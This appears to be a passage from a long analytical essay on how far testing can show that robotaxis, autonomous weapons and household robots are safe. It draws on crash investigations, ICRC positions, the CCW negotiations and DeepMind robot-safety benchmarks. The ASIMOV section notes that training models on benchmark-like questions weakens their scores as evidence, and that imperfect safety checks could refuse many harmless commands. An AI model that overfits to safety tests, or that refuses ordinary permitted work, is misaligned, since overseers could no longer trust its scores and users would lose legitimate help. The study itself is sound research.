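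Often the attacker does not see the result. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it could not send pictures back. Ukrainian investigators had the wreckage and the bodies. The Russian side, which could have corrected the software, may have learned only that the tanks were still standing.

Robotaxis are easier to study than armed drones because the car normally stays at the scene, American rules require the company to report the crash, and police records show how often human drivers injure people on similar streets. Armies have no comparable figure for how often soldiers in the same conditions attack the wrong person. A good combat record can therefore show that a drone gets past jamming and hits what it aims at, but it provides little evidence that the drone avoids harming civilians.

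### Bystanders who never agreed to the test

Staged use gathers its evidence by exposing people to a risk that nobody has yet measured. Bystanders, such as a child crossing the road, have not chosen to take that risk as a robotaxi's passengers have. After the Santa Monica collision, critics called the cars a dangerous experiment on public streets, according to College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder has urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities.

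Defenders reply that nobody consents individually to human drivers either, including teenagers who learn on public roads. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Adkins complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo testified to the US Senate that its technology has a "proven" and "positive" effect on road safety. If a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous human driver, pedestrians benefit even though they didn't consent to it.

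That last reply is much stronger now than it was in 2020. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, and the company can show that they injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do on the same kinds of streets. People who encountered the first driverless cars in Phoenix had no such evidence, and Waymo's record doesn't show that a new company's first fleet is safe.

A public vote would give residents a say, though it would still bind those who voted no. Other protections do not require anyone's individual consent. A company could publish in advance how many injuries would make it stop testing, let outsiders check the count, and keep safety drivers in the cars until the first results are in. Medical researchers use similar stopping rules even when every patient has agreed to take part.

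None of this is easy to apply to weapons tested in combat. Civilians in a war zone cannot vote on a foreign army's software, and often cannot leave the area where it operates. The army can promise to stop after a certain number of mistaken attacks, but it usually has no reliable count of them.

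## The view that weapons that cannot be tested must be restricted or banned

Staged use of a weapon puts civilians at risk while an army finds out how the weapon behaves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, wants states to rule out such use of the most dangerous autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2021) attributes the risks to the difficulty of anticipating and limiting what autonomous weapons do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

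The argument and the proposed treaty cover only some autonomous weapons. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC asks states to prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others.

### From the law of attack to a prohibition

Under the laws of war, a commander may attack only combatants and military objectives, and may not use a weapon whose effects nobody can limit. A gunner who picks a target can apply these rules to it. A person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) concludes that this person must judge, before switching the weapon on, every strike it might make while it is active.

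To do that, the commander must foresee how the weapon will behave. The ICRC thinks this is impossible when the software is so opaque that nobody can explain its output, or when it keeps learning after launch. Drones in a swarm may also react to one another in ways that nobody planned.

A weapon can be unpredictable without complex software. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine reliably explodes when someone steps on it, but the soldier who buries it cannot know who that will be and could not find out by testing more mines.

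More testing of opaque software helps, but it can still miss a fault that matters in a particular place. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical month-long operation in which drones kill several civilians because their software misreads a pattern on traditional local clothing. The testers had included typical local clothing, but the error occurs only at a certain viewing angle.

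Suppose the pattern and the angle that together trigger the fault coincide in one of every 150,000 test encounters. A test of 30,000 encounters would miss the fault about 82 percent of the time. In a valley where many people wear the pattern, the two might coincide once in 500 encounters. Drones that met 1,000 civilians there in a month would attack about two of them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it names machine-learning weapons as likely examples. Its case is strong for weapons that keep learning, because they change after testers examine them. It is weaker for software that developers freeze before use, because testers can measure how often that software makes mistakes in given conditions, and commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery. But shells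 scatter around a point that the gunner chose, while a recognition error can send a drone to any truck in its search area.

For autonomous weapons that remain legal, the ICRC proposes limits that would leave the commander fewer possible strikes to judge.

| Proposed limit | How it helps the commander |
|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | Their legal status rarely changes between launch and strike |
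| Limit the area and duration | Fewer unexpected people and vehicles appear |
| Limit the number of strikes | One fault cannot cause an unlimited number of attacks |
| Use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | A mistake is less likely to hit either |
| Keep a human able to supervise and deactivate the weapon, or fit a self-destruct mechanism where that is not feasible | An attack can end when circumstances change |

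According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons other than mines already operate under similar limits. Militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and a human operator supervises nearly all of them.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons even if their software is predictable. Unlike a tank, a soldier can become illegal to attack within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is protected if the aim is to sell them but not if it is to help the enemy, and a camera may record exactly the same movements in both cases.

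Testers would also struggle to decide which responses are correct. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A weapon could pass every test that uses a staged surrender and still respond wrongly to a wounded man who waves incoherently.

Drones differ from artillery shells, which are lawful although they cannot recognise a surrender either. A gunner fires at people believed to be fighting at that moment, whereas a drone may circle for an hour before it finds somebody. In the attack near Bakhmut described earlier, the drone maker expected everything in the selected area to die, so a wounded soldier there would have been in as much danger as a farmer.

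### Objections that perfect tests would not answer

If a drone had attacked only lawful targets in a billion realistic encounters, the argument from unpredictability would have little force against it. Many opponents would still object, because they think a machine should not choose a person to kill.

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert saying that anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that diplomats may neglect the wider importance of human control if they discuss only compliance with the law.

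No test result can confirm or refute this moral objection, so it applies even to well-tested weapons. It does not cover a badly tested weapon that attacks only missiles, but the argument about testing does.

### What a weapons review must decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Few states are known to carry out these reviews. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that the United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

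The reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with chemical weapons, and whether the weapon is indiscriminate in all its normal uses. If the weapon passes, the reviewer may still have to restrict where and how the armed forces use it. Because no soldier chooses an autonomous weapon's targets, the reviewer also needs evidence of how the software tells lawful targets from unlawful ones.

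Whether a weapon's use is lawful can depend on the place. An automatic gun that protects a ship by shooting down missiles could be lawful to use in open sea with no other traffic, where its stray shells fall into the water. Using the same gun in a town could be unlawful, because it would drop shells on streets and might fire at a rescue helicopter.

The surroundings also affect how a reviewer should interpret an error rate. Suppose that in tests a drone attacks 90 percent of the tanks it sees and one in every 1,000 civilian trucks.

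| Place | Tanks seen | Civilian trucks seen | Tanks attacked | Civilian trucks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert front | 20 | 10 | 18 | 0.01 |
| Town | 2 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 5 |

In the town, the drone would attack nearly three civilian trucks for every tank. A reviewer who saw only the test scores could not know this, because the scores don't show how many trucks are in the town. A reviewer who also had that information could approve the drone for the desert and forbid its use in towns.

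The ICRC considers reviews essential but insufficient. Each state reviews its own weapons, and states disagree about which limits the existing law already imposes.

### Repeated and faster reviews

Developers can often retrain a weapon's software faster than testers can evaluate it. Wood and Hamilton point out that even a small adjustment to the training data can significantly change a model's behaviour. If reviewers wait until the weapon is ready for use, they may be examining an outdated version, and any defect they find may require changes to every version built since.

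Wood and Hamilton propose that legal and military advisers work inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. This should catch problems earlier, and the advisers could gather evidence both for the legal review and for the separate policy review that the Pentagon requires under Directive 3000.09. But the companies would decide whether to ask for advice, so the advisers could not replace an independent reviewer. They also couldn't shorten the 30,000-encounter test described earlier, which would still take 300 days.

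Kwik would continue the assessment after deployment. In his example, several platoons report similar killings. If they share those reports promptly, commanders can stop using the drones in that region while reviewers look for the cause. He accepts that the first deaths may be unavoidable and wants to prevent more. This is clearly better than dismissing each killing as an accident, but it works only if the army recognises that the victims were civilians. It may not, as the earlier example of farmers mistaken for soldiers shows.

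### Anthropic's refusal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a narrower argument in a public statement in February 2026. He wrote that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

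The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. When Anthropic kept its conditions, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

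The Pentagon's reply is mainly about who should decide how the armed forces use a model. It doesn't answer Amodei's claim about reliability, because a weapon's legality depends partly on how reliably it distinguishes targets. His objection is narrower than the ICRC's, since it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, while the ICRC would still ban weapons that target people.

### Three replies to the case for a ban

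Human soldiers are also unpredictable, because they get tired and frightened, and some take revenge. Armies do not require proof that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian, so it may seem unreasonable to require that proof for a machine. If soldiers wrongly attack one in 2,000 of the civilians they meet and a drone wrongly attacks one in 10,000, banning the drone and sending soldiers instead would lead to 400 more mistaken attacks per million encounters.

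The reply is sound if those rates are known, but armies have no reliable figure for either. Copies of a machine also share its faults, so if one drone misreads a clothing pattern, 1,000 drones with the same software will misread it too. Soldiers' mistakes can also spread, for instance through bad orders, but one frightened soldier does not make every other soldier fire.

A second reply is that limiting a weapon's use can replace fully predicting its behavior. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it detects, and detects 50 an hour while searching a large area. On ten-hour flights, it would make one mistaken attack every two flights on average. If its users confine it to a tenth of the area for half an hour, it would detect two or three vehicles per flight and make one mistaken attack every 400 flights on average, without anyone having to improve or explain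 the software.

The ICRC accepts this reasoning for weapons it would restrict, but not for weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain. Its position seems too strict for a weapon confined to an empty stretch of sea, where physical limits may protect civilians whatever the software does. This argument is weaker on land, because an army must know who is inside the area and who might enter it, and that is hardest to know in the contested places where armies often want autonomous weapons.

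The third reply is that a ban may lead to more civilian deaths. A drone does not fire out of fear, and an army can let it hold fire because no soldier dies if the drone is lost. A small, accurate drone might also replace an artillery barrage. At a meeting in September 2026, Russia argued that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm under the laws of war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

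Supporters of autonomous weapons say they would spare civilians. The ICRC answers that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. That is a reason to distrust the claim, but it does not separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of the armies' other weapons and decisions. Supporters, in turn, need to know how often a drone attacks by mistake in real use to show that it would spare civilians, and tests can rarely establish that. The proposed ban would also allow armies to use accurate drones whose targets a person selects.

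### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated December 18, would prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. It is less demanding about testing. States "should" conduct tests and evaluations, including realistic simulations of the places of use, to understand what the weapon can and cannot do. They should also review changes that significantly affect how it selects or attacks targets. The draft sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials and does not require an independent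 tester. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked for this section of the draft to become legally binding.

By July 2026 the draft set stricter requirements for tests. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft's provisions for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for target selection that is "adequately predictable and reliable". It criticised the draft for not banning anti-personnel weapons and for no longer limiting targets to those that are military by nature.

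The group adopted a final report on September 4. Its chair said the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances can be understood. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations.

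In November the convention's members met to decide what to do with the text. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" on November 21. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

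According to JURIST, the expert group will draft that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. For now, no state has a new duty to test its weapons or to keep untested ones out of use.

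Supporters could instead call a negotiating conference, which Stop Killer Robots says requires a majority of the convention's members, or at least 65. The coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. A treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the states that most need to be bound, but it could still influence others, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. The ICRC reports far fewer mine victims since that ban, although some military powers still refuse to give up the weapon before their adversaries do.

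## Whether simulated people and test tracks can stand in for real bystanders

Testers cannot ethically send a child into the path of a moving car or point a live autonomous weapon at a farmer to see whether it fires. For the most dangerous encounters, they use substitutes such as dummies, simulated pedestrians, recordings, generated videos or written questions.

People who trust these tests argue that a substitute only has to reproduce what the machine responds to. A laser scanner measures distances, so a foam figure of the right size may serve as well as a child. Sceptics answer that nobody knows in advance what learned software responds to. They add that real bystanders react to the machine by waiting, stepping back or running, and that most substitutes do not.

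### Dummies and actors

On a test track, a motor moves a dummy across the road along a set path while a real car approaches. This is a good way to test braking. The NTSB cites tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, in which a 2017 Volvo S90 avoided an adult dummy crossing the road at car speeds up to 37 mph.

A test-track dummy with a preset starting time moves the same way whatever the car does, so it cannot reproduce encounters in which a pedestrian reacts to the car. For example, a robotaxi might slow for a woman at the kerb, who takes this as a sign that she can cross and steps out. If the software had predicted that she would wait, the car would brake late.

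People also change their behaviour as they get used to a machine, and no test before deployment can include habits they have not yet formed. Liu and colleagues warn that late braking and near misses may erode other road users' confidence and make them hesitate. Pedestrians could instead begin to walk out in front of robotaxis if they learn that the vehicles nearly always stop.

Armies can test with real people if the weapon is unarmed. When an actor carries a shovel past the weapon, the camera records a real person's body and walk, but the actor knows that the weapon cannot fire and may not react as a frightened farmer would. The farmer might run, lie flat or lift the shovel, and the software may mistake those movements for a soldier's.

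### Simulated pedestrians and recorded scenes

A simulated pedestrian can react to the car only in ways its programmers have modelled. If they base the model on encounters with human drivers, it may wrongly predict how pedestrians react to an empty car, which has no driver to make eye contact with. Some simulations also bypass the car's sensors, as the Autoware trial did.

A recording from a real street avoids some of these problems because the people in it look and move like people, but they cannot respond to anything new. Suppose a man in the recording waited at the kerb because the car did not slow down. If developers replay the scene with new software that does slow down, a real man might step out, but the recorded one still waits. The replay becomes less informative as the new software's driving differs more from the original drive.

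Recordings also contain few dangerous moments. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) use a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict, drawn from a large study of everyday driving, to find which kinds a collection of recordings lacks. They note that many of the critical kinds are scarce because they are rare on the road. Recording more ordinary driving will therefore mostly add more of the kinds a company already has.

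One remedy is to use crashes recorded by surveillance cameras. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, started with about 1,000 videos and kept roughly 144 crashes involving 385 road users. The videos show people reacting to danger. The researchers labelled 142 cases in which someone braked and 86 in which someone swerved in a way that made the situation safer, and 83 in which someone made it worse by not reacting. When they used these crashes to guide how they created training scenarios, simulated cars completed their drives 9.2 percent more often on average.

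That is useful for training, but it does not show that the scenarios occur at realistic rates. The researchers also had to estimate each vehicle's position from ordinary video, and they left out unavoidable collisions. What a car does after one can still matter a great deal, as a 2023 crash in San Francisco showed.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been approaching at about 45 mph. The NTSB determined from the car's records that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

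| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
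| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle was usually to follow its lane. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded those past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects that would stay still or travel alongside the car.

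The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The software predicted a collision with the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The safety operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

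A plausible test would have included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, since Uber's operators had met such pedestrians on the road and were trained to expect them. The result would have depended on what stood in for the pedestrian. The software might have classified a dummy without a bicycle as a pedestrian throughout, predicted its path correctly and passed. A simulation that gave the software each object's true type would have hidden the fault. Testers probably needed real sensors and a figure pushing a bicycle to expose it.

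After the Uber crash, Thatcham Research in Britain restaged the encounter on a track, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. That car had the factory emergency braking that Uber had switched off to prevent radar interference. The test shows that a track can reproduce an encounter once somebody knows what to stage, but it does not show how Uber's own software would have classified the dummy.

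Road testing had not given enough warning either. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. By the zero-failure formula, driving that far without a death shows only that the cars kill someone less than once in about 190,000 miles. Operators could also take over, so some of the software's mistakes would not have led to crashes.

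Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. It told investigators that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. That may well be true, but Uber's engineers had changed the software after studying this crash, so the result is not evidence that their simulator would have revealed the fault beforehand.

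Even a dummy that copied the woman's movements perfectly would not reproduce any expectations that guided them. The NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgment, but could not tell whether she misjudged the car's speed or assumed that it would brake for her. If she expected it to brake, her path depended partly on what she thought the car would do.

### The crash in San Francisco

In the San Francisco crash, on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis in which the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds.

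The woman landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car would have had to start braking the moment she landed to avoid hitting her. It began braking a quarter of a second before contact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car then stopped, and an attentive human driver would have stayed there. The software instead went through the following steps:

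- It had to decide which side of the car had hit something. It relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when only the woman's raised leg was visible to the laser sensors it used for this.
- From that data it calculated that she was beside the car, so it recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one.
- For a side collision, Cruise had programmed the car to pull over instead of staying where it was.
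- The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software therefore commanded the car to move.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A left-side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

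A tester would be unlikely to stage the whole sequence, in which a second car throws a pedestrian into the first one's path. But a tester could have staged the end of it without the Nissan, by placing a dummy low on the ground against the front bumper and checking that the car stayed still. A test that ends at the moment of contact would not check what the car does next.

Other parts of the failure would have been harder to reproduce. The car's traction control activated because the woman was resisting its movement, which a limp dummy would not do. The map error would not have appeared on a test track, because the track has its own map. A simulated street built from Cruise's map would have put the edge of the lane in the same wrong place, so pulling over would have looked correct.

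Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of such a collision in 5 million miles is between 5 and 39 percent, so the company could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault. Cruise had the crash to guide it and spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations, but its estimate still covered a tenfold range.

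### Extreme tests and ordinary crashes

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that good software can fail when testers fill their simulations with the most extreme events they can create. Many methods create situations that no car could physically handle, because their designers did not first consider how hard the car can brake.

A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the simulator makes a pedestrian appear 5 metres ahead, the car will reach the pedestrian whatever its software does. Li and colleagues call such a result a false rejection.

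The test is unfair if the tester also set the car's speed. But if the car's software chose the speed, the collision may still show that the car drives too fast where people could be hidden.

Realistic dangerous situations are also hard to generate. Stoler and colleagues find that leading methods still tend to make the other drivers much too aggressive. If simulated drivers do whatever they can to cause a crash, developers may spend months fixing failures that would rarely happen, or make the car so cautious that other vehicles rear-end it.

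Tests can also be too easy to distinguish a careful driver from a reckless one, a problem Li and colleagues call false acceptance. In their example, a car approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed, so both drivers would pass.

Choosing tests of medium difficulty does not completely solve the problem. Testers usually assume a car that passes a hard test would also pass an easier one of the same kind. Li and colleagues call software with this property "rational", and most of the eight open driving systems they tested lacked either this property or a related kind of consistency. A system that is not rational might stop for a car that cuts in 10 metres ahead but hit one that cuts in at 15 metres, because at the longer distance it tries to overtake. For such systems, testers have to run the easy cases as well.

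Crash records give another reason to test ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that more than 90 percent of driverless-car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A company that tested only rare emergencies would miss most of the circumstances in which its cars crash. When NHTSA investigated Cruise, it found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, where cars routinely encounter pedestrians.

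Testers need to cover unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones, because unusual conditions can be more dangerous per mile even if 90 percent of crashes happen in ordinary ones. If 99 percent of driving takes place in ordinary conditions, the remaining 1 percent produces 10 percent of the crashes, and each mile in unusual conditions would be about 11 times as dangerous.

### Robots in generated video

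A household robot may encounter far more kinds of objects and instructions than testers can set up by hand, and some combinations are too dangerous to try. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests in generated video instead. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots.

The simulation starts with an image of a real scene. The control software chooses the robot's next movements, and the video model generates what the robot's four cameras would show if the robot made them. The software then chooses the next movements from these images. This continues for eight seconds, and then a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

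To check the simulator, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In familiar scenes, they compared eight versions of the control software on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

A simulator can rank versions of a robot correctly and still get all their success rates wrong. Suppose three versions succeed 90, 60 and 30 percent of the time, and the simulator predicts 45, 30 and 15 percent. Each prediction is half the real rate, even though the ranking and the correlation are perfect. Developers can still use those results to choose the best version, but a regulator cannot use them to decide whether the robot injures people rarely enough.

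A simulator that underestimates how often a robot completes its task may also underestimate how much harm the robot can do. If simulated robots drop things more often than real ones do, the simulator may miss harms that occur only after a successful grasp, such as handing somebody a knife blade first.

The team also edited the starting images, adding a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best version of the software, the simulator predicted fairly well which kinds of change would reduce success most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but there were only four kinds of change, so it is based on very few data points. The videos also showed that some failures happened because the robot reached for a more familiar object, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

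For safety tests, the team used an AI model to select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as a request for "the bottle" when one of several bottles is dangerous. The team reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour with real robots, so the simulator can find real hazards. To learn how many it misses, they would also have to use real robots to stage scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

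These tests are far too short to measure rare injuries. Eighty safe attempts would show only that the robot does something dangerous less than about once in 27 attempts. The video model also generates the reactions of any person in the video, so the simulation may leave out things that happen in a real kitchen, such as a toddler grabbing at the robot's arm.

### Written questions for a robot's model

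A cheaper test is to ask the robot's language and vision model whether an instruction is safe. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV, a set of such questions created at Google DeepMind.

Some of the questions began as ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One AI model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. A second model edited the picture, and the first then wrote instructions to go with it. In one case, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child and crush the trash with its gripper. Other questions come from hospital injury reports, including one about a man slicing carrots without the guard on his slicer.

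Most of the collection's roughly 2.9 million instructions are for training. The evaluation part has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. The score is the share of questions on which the model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable.

Sermanet and colleagues also gave the models written rules of behaviour, which they call a constitution. Automatically revising one set of rules raised agreement with people from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. The best rules reached 84.3 percent, which still left disagreement on about one question in six.

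An agreement score does not measure how often a robot will fail. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and its model judges each kind correctly 84 percent of the time. It would accept one or two of the dangerous commands and refuse about 158 harmless ones, which might lead its owner to switch off the safety check.

Developers can also train for the test. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, states that the company trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on questions of this kind. This is a sensible way to improve the models, but it makes their scores weaker evidence about dangers unlike those in the questions.

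The largest gap is between what the model answers and how the robot moves. A model may correctly answer that a robot should not point a knife at a person, yet the software that controls the arm may still swing the blade past someone's face. The robot that reached for the banana had a clear instruction and still went to the wrong object. A high score is therefore better evidence that the model recognises a danger described to it than that the robot will avoid danger in practice.

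Low scores are more informative than high ones. If a model approves a plainly dangerous command in writing, developers have good reason not to let it control a robot arm, unless another part of the robot would block the action. To find out how well a high score predicts safe behavior, researchers could give the same requests to a real robot, with a foam knife and a dummy, and compare its movements with the model's written answers.

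### Predictions made before the results are known

There is good reason to trust a simulator when it correctly predicts results that its builders have not yet seen. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash did not meet this standard. Neither did the Michigan team's traffic model, which matched the state's crash rate because the researchers had adjusted it to match. DeepMind's comparison with real robots came closer, but it took place in a laboratory without bystanders.

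In a better check, the company would use the simulator to predict how many crashes of each kind its cars will have over the next 50 million miles in named cities. It would give the predictions to an outsider, who would compare them with the actual crashes once the cars had driven those miles. If the company changed the cars' software or the simulator before then, it would have to start again.

Waymo's record gives an idea of how well real crash counts could test a simulator's predictions. At their rate up to June 2026, Waymo's cars would be in about 34 injury crashes over 50 million miles. If a simulator predicted 34 and was right about the underlying rate, the real count would still vary by chance, falling between about 23 and 46 in 95 percent of cases. A simulator that predicted only half the true number would almost certainly fail the test.

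The check is much weaker for pedestrians. At Waymo's rate, a fleet would have only one or two injury crashes involving a pedestrian in 50 million miles, and any count from zero to four would fit the prediction. A simulator that predicted half the true number would pass nearly nine times in ten. Deaths are rarer still, so a company cannot confirm a simulator's predicted death rate until its fleet has driven much farther.

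Testers can partly get around this by predicting more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses and how long pedestrians wait before stepping out in front of an empty car. These predictions would also test how people react to the machine, which most substitutes leave out. But a simulator that predicts near misses accurately could still be wrong about deaths, if the deaths come from faults like Cruise's that play no part in most near misses.

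Robot makers could run the same check in a few warehouses, where they can count every contact with a worker. Armies would find it much harder, because they rarely have a reliable count of the civilians their weapons attack. They can compare a simulation with a trial on a test range, but the range also uses stand-ins for civilians, either actors or dummies.

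## What testing can show when people try to defeat the machine

A simulator that predicts ordinary encounters well can still be of little use to an army, because opponents who have studied a weapon will avoid ordinary encounters. Few people on a city street want a robotaxi to hit someone, but fighters want an autonomous weapon to miss them, and thieves want a guard robot to overlook them. They look for situations in which the machine fails and create them on purpose.

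Testers can try to measure a robotaxi's failure rate because hazards such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans occur about as often from one month to the next. Road users' habits change, but not because someone is trying to exploit the car's weaknesses. An adaptive adversary deliberately creates situations that the machine handles badly, so a failure rate that testers measured beforehand predicts very little.

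### How one known flaw changes the failure rate

Suppose a robot guards the fence of a depot and fails to detect people in one unusual posture. Ordinary passers-by take that posture once in a million encounters. If the robot meets 1,000 people a day, it will overlook somebody about once every three years. A test with 30,000 ordinary encounters has a 97 percent chance of never including the posture.

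Then a thief discovers the flaw and tells his friends, and they all approach the fence in that posture. The robot misses 100 percent of them, a million times the old failure rate, although nobody has changed the robot.

In ordinary use, a machine's failure rate depends on how common each situation is and how often the machine fails in it. Opponents who know the machine's weaknesses will choose the situation in which it fails most often, so its failure rate against them is its failure rate in that situation, however rare the situation is in ordinary use. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it weights each failure by its frequency in ordinary use, so a one-in-a-million flaw adds almost nothing to the estimate.

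When people try to defeat a machine, the useful measure is how it performs in the worst case. Testers have to limit the opponents' resources, since an opponent with unlimited resources can defeat any machine. They might assume five intruders with everyday materials and a week to watch the robot, and then test whether any of them gets past it. The result applies only to opponents within those limits, but it doesn't depend on how often each tactic was used in the past.

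Opponents may also interfere with a machine's sensors, communications or software, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that there are few proven ways to test a machine's vulnerability to such interference.

### What a red team can establish

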